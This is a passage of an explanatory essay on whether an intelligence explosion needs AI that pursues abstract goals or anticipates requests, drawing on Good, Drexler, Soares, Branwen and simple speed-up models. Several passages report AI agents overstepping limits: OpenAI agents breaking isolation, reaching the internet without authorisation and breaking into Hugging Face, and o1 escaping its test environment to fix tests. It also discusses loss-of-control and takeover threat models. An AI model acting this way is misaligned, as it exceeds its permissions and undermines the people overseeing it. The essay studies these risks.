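# Does an intelligence explosion require AI that takes abstract goals and anticipates requests?

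## What the question means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Researchers disagree about whether one could happen and what it would take, including what kind of help AI would have to give. AI that carries out exact instructions can speed up research considerably. AI that needs only a broad goal, or that does the next piece of work before anyone asks for it, would seem to speed it up more. The question is whether an intelligence explosion, or some other dangerous gain in capability, requires AI of this second kind.

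### The explosion and the loop

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations of the passage omit that condition.

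Under Good's definition, the question about goals and requests hardly arises, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity can also pursue a vague aim and work out what its users want. People use their intellects to do both. The question matters for a machine that excels at AI design but may be poor at much else. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, makes roughly this narrower argument. Once a machine surpasses people at designing AI, it can improve its own intelligence, which makes it better at the next round of improvement. How far this goes depends on how much extra intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to make itself smarter, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

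More recent writers define the explosion by its speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. In the feedback loop they describe, AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They focus on software improvements (algorithms, data, code) because a laboratory can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

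Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, steps that take time, such as long training runs, and tasks that are hard to automate. The question about abstract goals and anticipation mostly concerns the last of these. If people have to keep choosing the problems or telling the AI what they want next, those jobs could delay everything else. The size of the delay is hard to say because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how tightly those tasks would constrain the rest.

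Recursive self-improvement is a related idea with a stricter condition. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company adds that no system does this yet and that the outcome is not inevitable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes a weaker sense in which people remain involved. The strict sense is more useful here because it keeps recursive self-improvement distinct from an intelligence explosion. A system might build its successor unaided, but if each generation gained a little less than the last, no explosion would follow. Much of the dispute is over whether an explosion could happen while people still choose the problems.

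### Handing over a goal

Goals vary in how abstract they are. Anthropic's essay describes how the company's engineers get more open-ended work as they gain experience, and the same stages work equally well for grading the goals given to an AI.

A specified task is one whose goal and test of success a person has fixed in advance. An engineer asked to fix a broken export button has a specified task, because someone else has already identified the fault and everyone can tell when the button works again. Specified tasks can still be hard. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic acknowledges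 that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and they provide little evidence about the speed of real training runs. They do show that an AI can far exceed human performance on a task when someone else chooses the goal and the measure of success.

Abstract goal delegation means giving an AI a broad aim and leaving it to work out the tasks, the method and when the work is done. A manager does the same when asking an experienced engineer to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. The engineer decides what to measure, which suspicion to follow first and when the explanation is good enough to stop. Anthropic says that Claude can already work this way in engineering, where people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. The company counts 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads" from a high-level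 request.

The most senior people have to choose the goals themselves, such as what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people at this. An AI might be excellent at investigating any slow network it is given, yet poor at judging whether that network is worth investigating.

The line between accepting a goal and choosing one blurs as the goal gets broader. An AI told to "make the next model better at mathematics" has been given its goal, but it must still pick a few of dozens of possible projects. That takes research judgement, meaning skill at choosing problems and next steps and at knowing which results to trust. An AI that could take on very broad goals would therefore already be doing much of what senior researchers do, and a person would set only the overall goal. This makes the claim that AI "can handle abstract goals"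 ambiguous, since it could refer to fixing a slow network or to running a research programme.

### Anticipating a person

"Anticipation" covers at least three abilities, which people often conflate when they talk about helpful assistants. Suppose a student has a chemistry test on Friday and her AI assistant can read her calendar.

An AI assistant could anticipate a student's requests in three ways. The first is request prediction, which means guessing the next instruction a particular person would give. On Tuesday, for example, the assistant might predict that by Wednesday evening she will type "make me some flashcards". The second is need inference, which means working out a need or preference that a person has implied but not stated. If she asks how long chapter six is, the assistant might work out that she wants to know whether she can finish it before Friday. The third is unprompted action,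 which means starting work or offering help without a request. The assistant might make the flashcards on Tuesday and offer them to her.

Each of these abilities can occur without the others. An assistant could predict that she will request flashcards but wait for her to ask. A calendar program that sends a reminder a day before every event with "test" in its title acts unprompted but predicts nothing about her. She may most need sleep on Thursday night but will never request it, so the best guess about her need can conflict with the best guess about her next message. A proactive assistant uses one or more of these abilities, as some consumer products now do.

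In a research laboratory, predicting requests also differs from research judgement, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern what comes next. In one test, Anthropic collected moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each model what it would do next. A separate model that could see how the session ended then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. A model that predicted requests perfectly would do badly on this test, because it would propose the researcher's own detour. If better next steps are what speed up research, then predicting a researcher's next instruction is valuable only as far as the instruction is a good one.

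### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

An intelligence explosion "requires" an ability if the explosion cannot happen without it. The ability is then a necessary condition, as oxygen is for fire. A sufficient condition brings the outcome about, given the rest of the circumstances. Oxygen isn't sufficient for a fire. A lit match in a dry haystack is sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because lightning could also start the fire. An accelerant such as petrol is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it makes a house fire spread faster.

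Much of the evidence about abstract goals and anticipation concerns only whether these abilities speed up research. If researchers get more done when they can hand an AI a broad problem, that ability helps, but an intelligence explosion might still be possible without it. An AI's ability to take on a broad aim also wouldn't make an explosion likely, because diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could still stop one.

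Defining an intelligence explosion by its speed complicates the question. If the fire brigade always arrives within ten minutes, a slow fire never destroys the house, but petrol could make it burn fast enough to do so. AI research may have a similar threshold. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. An ability that merely speeds up research could push it past such a threshold, but it would be necessary only if nothing else could. More computing power, more copies of the same AI, or better performance on tasks that people specify might make up the difference instead.

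### Three outcomes

People who worry about an intelligence explosion often have different events in mind, and the two abilities matter to different degrees for each.

One event is faster AI research under human direction, in which people choose the problems, give the instructions and judge the results while AI does a growing share of the work in between. Neither ability is necessary for *some* acceleration of this kind, since an AI that only optimises code to a fixed test already saves its users time. Anthropic argues that, on a conservative reading of its evidence, the acceleration will compound even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because each researcher will steer far more work than before. However, Anthropic is assessing its own product, and it reports in the same essay that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Still, a large enough speedup would meet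 Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion, even with people in charge.

Taking abstract goals and anticipating requests look most like accelerants in this setting. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An AI that needed fewer instructions would wait less, and so would one that correctly guessed the next instruction and started on it. But the 80% figure may be a poor measure of how much research time this would save, because one person can keep several sessions open, and a session that sits idle while its user thinks about a result may not be delaying the research.

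A loop with no humans in it is a different event, which corresponds to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work that people would have to give up into execution, review and decision-making. They split decision-making into setting the direction of research and authorising consequential steps, such as an expensive training run. They find that companies have handed over less decision-making than execution or review. They count the handover as complete only when AI agents (models that use tools repeatedly to take many steps on one task) have both the capability and the authority to do all of this work. A company could withhold authority from a system that was able to direct its own research, or grant it to one that was not.

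The case for abstract goals is most plausible here, because nobody remains to break the aim into tasks. Whether the AI strictly needs to take abstract goals depends on how much people could write into the process beforehand, for instance by fixing a score that every new model must beat. Request prediction becomes almost irrelevant, because no person is giving instructions. Need inference still affects whether the successors do what people would have wanted, but a loop could run very fast even if they did not.

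Other dangers need no loop. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI capabilities stayed at their mid-2026 level. It gives the example of Project Glasswing, where Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software in the first weeks. Looking for flaws in a named program is close to a specified task, because a person chooses the target and a working attack shows that the search succeeded. An attacker could give the same instruction as a defender, and would not need an assistant that anticipates it. Chan and colleagues also allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general.

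Loss of control doesn't require self-improvement either. Pistillo and colleagues say that the risks they describe "do not hinge on" it, or on an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents in the group set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had chosen the agents' task, but the harm came from steps that nobody had asked for.

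Some dangers fall between these cases, because they would follow from fast research in general, whoever directs it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. The resulting dangers it lists include new biological weapons, drone swarms and a seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable AI. People trying to seize power may want an AI that waits for instructions and follows them closely.

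## Arguments about whether self-improving AI must be given abstract goals

In much of the early writing about an intelligence explosion, a single machine rewrites itself. Such a machine needs some aim, because without one it couldn't distinguish improvements from other changes. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how AI could improve AI without any such machine.

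### Drexler's services

Drexler bases his account on services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. One of his main examples is translation. A translation system might use deep knowledge of history or chemistry to get a sentence right, but it would have nothing left to do once it had finished the sentence. Drexler calls such work bounded because it has a limited purpose, a limited budget and an end.

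1. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better model architectures. None of them requires competence at everything.
2. If AI keeps advancing, AI systems will be able to take over any task that people do, a piece at a time.
3. AI systems will therefore be able to take over every task in AI research, with different systems doing different tasks.
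4. Better AI systems speed up AI research, and faster research produces better AI systems.
5. Conclusion: AI could improve AI at an accelerating rate without any single system that pursues a general goal.

In this loop, research services produce algorithms, architectures and training methods. Builder services combine these into working systems and train each system for a particular job. Some of those jobs are themselves research or building, so some of the new systems replace the old research and builder services. No system has to alter itself, because a builder makes a better builder, much as a machinist can use one lathe to make the parts for a more accurate one.

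Drexler leaves the aims to people, who he thinks can set them from outside the loop. A person who carries out a research step can delay every step after it, but the loop can continue while people set objectives and judge results, for instance by checking whether a new component works well in real applications. How much delay this avoids depends on how often the loop has to wait for a judgement. Other people can monitor the work for signs of danger. As automation spreads, Drexler expects people to move from technical work towards describing tasks in general terms and evaluating the results.

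Drexler states as an assumption that AI can take over any human task. Anyone who doubts that AI will learn to choose good research problems therefore has reason to doubt the conclusion too. In 2019, Drexler expected that people would "for some time to come" keep inventing basic architectures and defining both the tasks and the options that automated searches explore. As long as people do this work, the services mostly speed up the testing of human ideas.

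Drexler treats the complete automation of AI research as the natural end of the trend, and objects only to the idea that a single "self" would do the improving. Scott Alexander (2019), in a *Book Review* of the report, took him to mean that the services would not improve themselves, and that human researchers would still have to turn their findings into something new. If so, the services model would be a reason to expect no explosion at all, but Drexler's text doesn't support this reading.

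There is some evidence that narrow systems can do more than people expect. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, AI researcher Richard Ngo observes that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, were solved by systems much less general than people had thought necessary. But chess has fixed rules and a fixed definition of winning, while in research somebody has to decide which tasks are worth doing and revise the list as results come in. It isn't obvious that this job can be bounded the way translation is.

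### Soares on obstacles

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that AI could do the hardest work without holding to a goal. He means long projects that nobody has done before, such as a large piece of engineering.

1. Long, novel projects run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can write a plan in advance that covers every possible obstacle.
3. A system that succeeds at such projects must therefore notice each obstacle, find a way round it and turn back towards the same target.
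4. A system that does this reliably acts as though it wants the target.
5. Conclusion: AI that succeeds at long, novel projects will act as though it wants things.

Soares uses "wants" here to describe behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it tends to reach it whatever its opponent does. The argument applies to an intelligence explosion only if improving AI far enough is itself a long, novel project. That seems reasonable, at least for an explosion that depends on new discoveries.

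The point about planning is hard to dispute. If a research programme has twelve stages and each could turn out in ten ways, a complete plan needs a trillion branches. It is far easier to use a system that reasons about the results it gets than to write such a plan.

The next step, that such a system must want things, is weaker. Soares's critics answer that a person could ask an AI, after each surprise, which action would now do most for the project. An hour later, the same AI could answer the same question about a rival project. It would be very good at finding ways around obstacles, but the person would be the one who kept returning to the goal. A defender of Soares can reply that the person contributes very little, since the AI interprets each surprise and works out what to do about it. That is true, but keeping track of the goal is a separate task from working out how to reach it, and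 a notebook could do the former.

The argument also doesn't show that anyone must *give* the AI an abstract goal. Soares thinks a capable AI will probably pursue something other than what its developers trained it on or asked for. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control. If he is right, an AI might pick up lasting aims while training on thousands of specified tasks, without anyone giving it an abstract goal.

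*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, makes the related claim that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had only a set of tests to complete. Both incidents lend some support to Soares's link between competence and persistence. They also count against the idea that persistence depends on an abstract goal, since people specified the tasks.

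Drexler argues, by contrast, that if developers optimise a system for one bounded task and penalise it for using computing power, it will lose whatever the task doesn't need. The o1 case isn't a clean test of this, because o1 is a general model rather than one optimised for a single task. But it suggests that giving a general model a narrow task is not enough to make it behave as narrowly as Drexler describes.

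### Improving a training method, twice

Suppose a laboratory wants to make a training method cheaper. It could divide the work among bounded services or give one AI the whole problem. The table compares the two approaches for an invented case. The "learning rate" in the table is a setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step.

| Stage | Bounded services | One abstract goal |
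|---|---|---|
| Aim | A person asks for the same test score with 20% less computing | A person asks for cheaper training without worse models |
| Where to look | A person chooses the learning rate and the order of the data | The AI chooses, and may look somewhere else entirely |
| Candidates | One service proposes 200 combinations of settings | The AI designs its own experiments |
| Trials | One service trains a small model on each combination, and another scores the results | The AI runs trials and decides what to measure |
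| Checking | A critic service looks for errors, and a person reads its report | The AI looks for errors and decides which results to trust |
| Full-size run | A person approves the cost | A person approves the cost |
| Stopping | The work ends after the 200 trials | The AI decides when it has done enough |

In the services version, a person chooses the aim and the area of search, then decides whether to believe the result and whether to pay for the full-size run. If the AI is given one abstract goal instead, the person only sets the aim and approves the cost. The laboratory could drop that approval too without the AI needing any new ability.

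The services version is the more familiar of the two. Drexler cites work from 2017 in which automated searches found better network designs and rules for updating a network during training, within limits that people set.

The two versions may do about equally well if everything goes to plan. But suppose the best settings work on the small model and fail on the full-size one. Every service has done its job correctly, and none is responsible for finding out why the result didn't carry over. An AI with the abstract goal might train models of four intermediate sizes, a task no one would have listed at the start. If it found that the gain shrinks steadily with size, it might stop tuning the learning rate and start filtering the data instead.

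One objection is that task decomposition breaks down when nobody knows the subtasks in advance. Drexler has a fairly good answer, which he illustrates with medical research. The work of curing cancer is divided among people who develop techniques, run experiments, allocate funding and review competing proposals, and this process keeps producing new tasks. Drexler thinks AI systems could fill most of these roles, including the managerial ones, with people overseeing the parts that affect human beings. Working out the next task is then one more service. After a failed full-size run, for example, an AI system providing that service would write the next assignment and stop.

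The answer works, but it changes what the services model shows. Once a laboratory has added the task-writing service, the director can type "make training cheaper" and leave the rest to the services. The director has then delegated an abstract goal, even though no single component received it. Drexler's argument therefore gives good reason to think that an explosion wouldn't need a single general-purpose agent, but much less reason to think that a loop with no people in it could do without abstract goals.

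People can stay in the self-improvement loop just to write each new task. A fast loop of this kind doesn't require giving AI abstract goals, but it has to wait for a person each time.

A laboratory could also try to remove the person without giving the AI an abstract goal. It might choose a fixed set of tests, let the services generate variations, and keep whatever raises the scores. Evolution worked somewhat like this and produced human intelligence without anyone giving it an aim, but it took so long that it is poor evidence that such a process could cause an intelligence explosion. Fixed tests also become useless once every new system gets full marks. Somebody then has to write a harder test, and choosing one that still measures something worthwhile takes research judgement.

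### Whether a chain of services is an agent

Drexler says that even if the services can together take a goal like "make training cheaper" and see it through, they are not an agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A client can speak to one service and then to its competitor, which nobody can do with a single agent. Some services are meant to oppose each other, as when one proposes a design and another criticizes it. A service that always gives the same output for the same input can't negotiate with other services or adjust its behaviour to suit their plans. Drexler concludes that such a collection need not pursue any one goal consistently.

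All of this concerns how the system is built, whereas Soares's test is about what it does. A construction firm can keep working on a tunnel for ten years despite floods, strikes and supplier bankruptcies, even if every employee works on short assignments and some are paid to find fault with the others' work. The firm wants the tunnel in Soares's sense. A set of services that recovered from the failed training run and went on cutting costs would want cheaper training in the same sense. So the services can be many systems, as Drexler argues, and still behave together like something with a goal, as Soares argues.

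In practice, the structure still affects how easily a director can change the goal. A director who wants the construction firm to stop digging has to persuade people who may have grown attached to the tunnel. In a services system, the director may be able to change one line in the task-writing service, and the service that trains small models will train them for the new purpose just as readily. It is less certain that this would stay so easy. In *Comments on CAIS* (short for Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"), Ngo (2019) accepted that separate services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did. But he thought that Drexler underestimated how far they would converge on something like one goal-directed agent, and that the model might fit the early period better than the dangerous period. Drexler concedes part of this. He says there is "no bright line" between safe services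 and unsafe agents, and he treats unintended agent-like behaviour as a real concern.

Developments since 2019 fit poorly with the picture of AI as many separate systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticizes him for saying little about foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A reader commenting on the essay went further, arguing that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. In June 2025, Drexler wrote in his newsletter *AI Prospects* that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

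The critics seem to be right about how the technology developed, but this bears only indirectly on whether abstract goals are necessary. A laboratory could use copies of one foundation model for every service in the table and give each copy a different bounded job. A system can have broad knowledge without a broad goal, as Drexler's translator example shows. But the two are now easier to combine, because when every service is already a general model, giving one copy the whole problem takes little more than a different instruction.

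### Tools, agents and competition

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AI tools won't last. The essay quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such tools. A tool, such as a route planner, works out which action would score best and shows it to the user. An agent, such as a self-driving car, also works out the best action but then takes it.

1. An agent can do anything that a tool can, since it can always give its answer and stop.
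2. An agent can also choose what to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. These choices make it more capable.
3. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action.
4. Buyers, companies and armies compete, so they will tend to choose the faster and more capable system.
5. Conclusion: agents will tend to replace tools.

Solid mathematics supports the claim about capability. Suppose a system has to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1, and can learn only whether a given number lies above or below it. If it receives examples at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the cut-off to within ε, or about a thousand for an accuracy of one part in a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) examples, or about ten for the same accuracy. Branwen cites gains of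 this form for toy problems, and many cases from machine learning where choosing the data, the learning rate or the network design improved the result.

But these are small choices. A system that picks its next example to locate a cut-off has a goal that someone else defined exactly. It is both an agent in Karnofsky's sense and a bounded service in Drexler's. Most of Branwen's technical examples are like this, so they show that AI research goes better when AI systems make decisions, but not that it needs an AI with an abstract goal.

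Branwen's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, has the same limitation. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players picked from moves that the programs suggested. By around 2007, he says, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. This illustrates well how a person in the loop can go from an asset to a liability, but the programs never took on an abstract goal, because the rules of chess defined winning from the beginning.

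Drexler replies to the argument from competition by separating fast decisions from important ones. People may have to let AI steer a missile or trade shares, because a human response would come too late. Strategic decisions can usually be made more slowly, and an AI that could make an excellent one could instead offer its user several excellent options. He points out that American nuclear strategy took decades of deliberation and still allows for an immediate response. Alexander was not convinced, because he thought that if a system of AI services were less effective than an agent, somebody would eventually feel pressure to build the agent.

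*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan to achieve a goal may recommend that its owner let it act, because the plan should make good use of the available resources and the tool is one of them. That seems right, but the owner can say no. Drexler also notes that developers can optimise advice for how well it would work if the client accepted it, in which case the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive.

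The two sides' forecasts are closer than they first appear. Drexler thought someone would probably build a general-purpose agent unless others actively prevented it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". *Aren’t AIs just tools?* notes that laboratories are already trying to build agents because their users want them.

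Branwen's argument that agents will win out doesn't show that an intelligence explosion requires them. That would take showing that a system of tools and bounded services could never improve AI fast enough to count as an explosion, which Branwen doesn't attempt. Competition may well decide which route developers take, and this matters a great deal for forecasting an explosion, but it doesn't make the other routes impossible.

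### Whether anyone has to predict the next request

All three writers can make their arguments without assuming that AI anticipates requests. Soares's system chooses its actions based on its target and what happens in the world. People appear in his account mainly as a possible obstacle, when they try to shut the system down. Branwen says that people who use a route planner want to be at their destination without doing any driving. To provide that, a car has to accept a destination, but it doesn't have to guess where its passenger will want to go tomorrow.

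Drexler comes closest to describing AI that anticipates requests. His services include interpreting requests, asking for clarification and modelling human concerns, and he expects builders to work partly from preferences that they infer, which is need inference. He also wants AI systems to learn to predict whether people would approve of an action, using news, fiction, law and much else. Such a model can predict that a laboratory director would be pleased with both cheaper training and a check for errors, but it may not be able to predict which she will ask for next.

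The training example shows where request prediction could enter. Let *h* stand for the results so far. In the services version with a person in the loop, the services wait for the director to look at *h* and choose the next task, *u*(*h*). A system with one lasting goal, *G*, instead chooses whichever task looks best for *G* given *h*. Once the director has supplied *G*, the system can make that choice without any further information about her.

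A services system could keep running in her absence if it had a model, *m*(*h*), that predicted her next instruction. When the best settings failed on the full-size model, *m* might predict that she would ask for a comparison at intermediate sizes, and the services could start it at once. These predictions replace her instructions, so the system needs no explicit statement of her overall goal, though in a sense that goal is still implicit in the pattern of predicted instructions.

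Under this arrangement, the work would probably drift from what she would have asked for. If each prediction had a 95% chance of matching her request, and the errors were independent, the chance of twenty matches in a row would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A mismatch does no harm if the predicted task is just as good as hers. But the model would have to guess how she would react to results she had never seen. Drexler suggests that systems ask for human advice when they expect people to care about a decision but are unsure whether those people would approve. That would limit the drift, but the work would sometimes have to wait for an answer.

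Instead of imitating its director, the laboratory could ask the task-writing service which experiment would most reduce the cost of training. The service would fill the same gap in the loop without needing to know anything about her.

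## Models of how fast research goes when people still give the instructions

If a laboratory's director writes every new task, the laboratory has to wait for her. How much this slows research depends on how long she takes and how fast the rest of the work has become. Computer engineers similarly use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run when only some of its parts can speed up. Anthropic applies the law to organisations, where the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace.

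### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a research project takes 100 days when people do everything. Let *h* be the share of that time that goes on human direction. AI then does all the other work *k* times faster, while direction takes as long as before. As a fraction of its old length, the project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*. The speed-up is the old length divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

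If *h* is 5% and *k* is 50, direction still takes 5 days, and the other 95 days of work shrink to 1.9. The project takes 6.9 days, so it goes about 14.5 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI, direction would still take 5 days, so the project cannot go more than 20 times faster.

Suppose request prediction replaces four fifths of the director's work and runs at the AI's speed. The director then spends one day, the predicted instructions take 0.08 of a day, and the other work still takes 1.9 days. The total is 2.98 days, a speed-up of about 34, and the ceiling on the speed-up rises to 100.

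These figures are only illustrations. They assume that the steps happen one after another, that the AI's work is as good as the work it replaces, that every predicted instruction is as good as the director's own, and that nothing else delays the project. The table shows how the speed-up changes with other values.

| Human direction, as a share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
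|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | None |

Cutting human direction from 5% to 1% of the work makes research about a third faster if the AI works at 10 times human speed, but more than four times as fast if it works at 1,000 times human speed. Predicting requests would therefore help much more when the AI is very fast.

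*h* is a share of the time the project took before AI, not of the time it takes with AI. In the first example, the director works for 5 of the 6.9 days, or 72% of the time. A laboratory whose researchers spend most of the day instructing AI could still have a small *h*.

The director could also use the 1.9 days of waiting to direct a second project. Her total output would then approach, but not exceed, 20 times the old level, because each project still needs five days of her attention. Hiring more directors would allow more projects, but it wouldn't speed up a series of discoveries in which each depends on the last, since each discovery would still take 6.9 days.

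The formula gives the same speed-up for any method that cuts the director's time by the same amount. If she gave one broad goal instead of five detailed instructions, and the AI worked out the rest, her five days might also fall to one and the speed-up would again be about 34. In this model, abstract goal delegation and request prediction are two ways to save the same time, so a laboratory that has one needs the other less.

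### Working ahead of the instructions

Request prediction can save time in two ways. In the more cautious one, the director still gives every instruction, but the AI guesses the next one and starts work while she is thinking. If the guess is right, the work is under way or finished when she speaks. Otherwise, the AI discards it and starts again.

This raises the speed-up from 14.5 to at most 20, the original ceiling, because the director still spends 5 days on the project. Suppose the project consists of many small steps, each split between her and the AI in the same proportion as the whole. If the AI guesses every instruction correctly, its 1.9 days of work fit inside her 5 days of thinking, and the speed-up is 20. If it guesses 90% correctly, the project takes 5.19 days and the speed-up is 19.3. For the speed-up to reach 34, she has to stop giving most of the instructions.

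In the bolder version, the director leaves and the AI carries on with predicted instructions. Suppose each guess is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *E* be the average number of right guesses before the first miss. The first guess fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the run has length zero. Otherwise the AI has made one right guess and is back where it started, with another *E* to come on average. So *E* = *p*(1 + *E*), which gives

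*E* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy, the AI averages 9 right guesses before its first miss. At 99%, it averages 99. If each step takes ten minutes, the first AI could work for an average of 90 minutes before a miss, and the second for 16.5 hours. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few points of accuracy. Runs also vary a lot. At 90%, one run in ten fails on the first guess, and about half contain six right guesses or fewer.

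In practice, errors would probably be correlated. A predictor might be right for hours during routine tuning and then wrong several times in a row after a surprising result. This could make the typical run longer than the formula suggests, but the errors would come when the director's choice matters most.

She also has to find the instruction she wouldn't have given. Nothing marks the tenth one as wrong, so when she comes back after 99 steps, she may have to read all of them. That reading is also human direction, and it uses up some of the time that the predictions saved.

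### Faster choices and better choices

A perfect copy of the director's choices would include her mistakes, like the detours in Anthropic's test of next research steps. If three in ten of the experiments she picks are useful, an AI that always predicts her next instruction will also pick a useful experiment three times in ten. The AI still helps by getting through the useless ones sooner.

If an AI saved her no time but its advice raised her success rate to six in ten, the laboratory would get useful results about 29 times as often as it did before AI (14.5 × 2), compared with about 34 times as often with the perfect predictor. Better research judgement could therefore make up for most of what the laboratory loses by keeping her in the loop.

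The comparison changes if computing power is scarce. A laboratory that can run only 100 experiments a month gets 30 useful results with the perfect predictor, however quickly the instructions arrive, and 60 with the good adviser.

Request prediction also can't improve once a model predicts the director's requests perfectly, whereas research judgement could keep improving long after it surpassed the director's. Request prediction alone therefore looks like a one-off gain, not the kind that leads to further gains, which an intelligence explosion needs.

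A partial exception is an AI that helps a junior researcher by predicting what the laboratory's best scientist would ask for. The junior researcher's projects would probably go better, but the extra judgement would come from the scientist, and the AI couldn't exceed that judgement by copying it.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

AI could make research 34 times faster without causing an explosion. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rose quickly enough, research would go fast for a while and then slow down. Economists describe this with the returns to research, *r*, where doubling the input multiplies the output by 2 to the power *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the example of software efficiency, or how well an AI algorithm uses its training computation. If doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency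 in the long run, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2.

Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters because AI researchers run on software. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at any given moment. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the second takes about 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fourth just over 4. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is one half, the second takes 24 months and the third 48.

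Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI can handle the entire development cycle, starting with formulating research questions. The scenario therefore includes delegating abstract goals to AI from the start, but it does not show that every route to an explosion requires this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports Forethought's estimate, based on past software progress, that discoveries do not make further discoveries easier fast enough for progress to accelerate without additional feedback. AI that does research could supply that feedback.

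Growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to sustain itself. The neutron level doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on the small fraction of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same multiplication on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

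Two recent mathematical papers treat delay as similarly important. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says the time taken to go round the loop has been neglected, and argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the delay with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further improvements.

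A person's effect on the loop therefore depends on her role in it. If she only approves each new model, she adds a fixed delay to each generation. For example, if every model can produce a successor twice as capable and her approval makes each generation take a month, capability still grows about 4,000-fold in a year. If she has to direct every piece of research, her workload grows as the AI gets faster, and the feedback weakens.

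The earlier formulas can be combined to show how much. Take the example with *r* = 2, but start with people doing research at normal speed and let each doubling of software efficiency double the AI's speed. If *A* is efficiency relative to the start, the rate of progress relative to the start is

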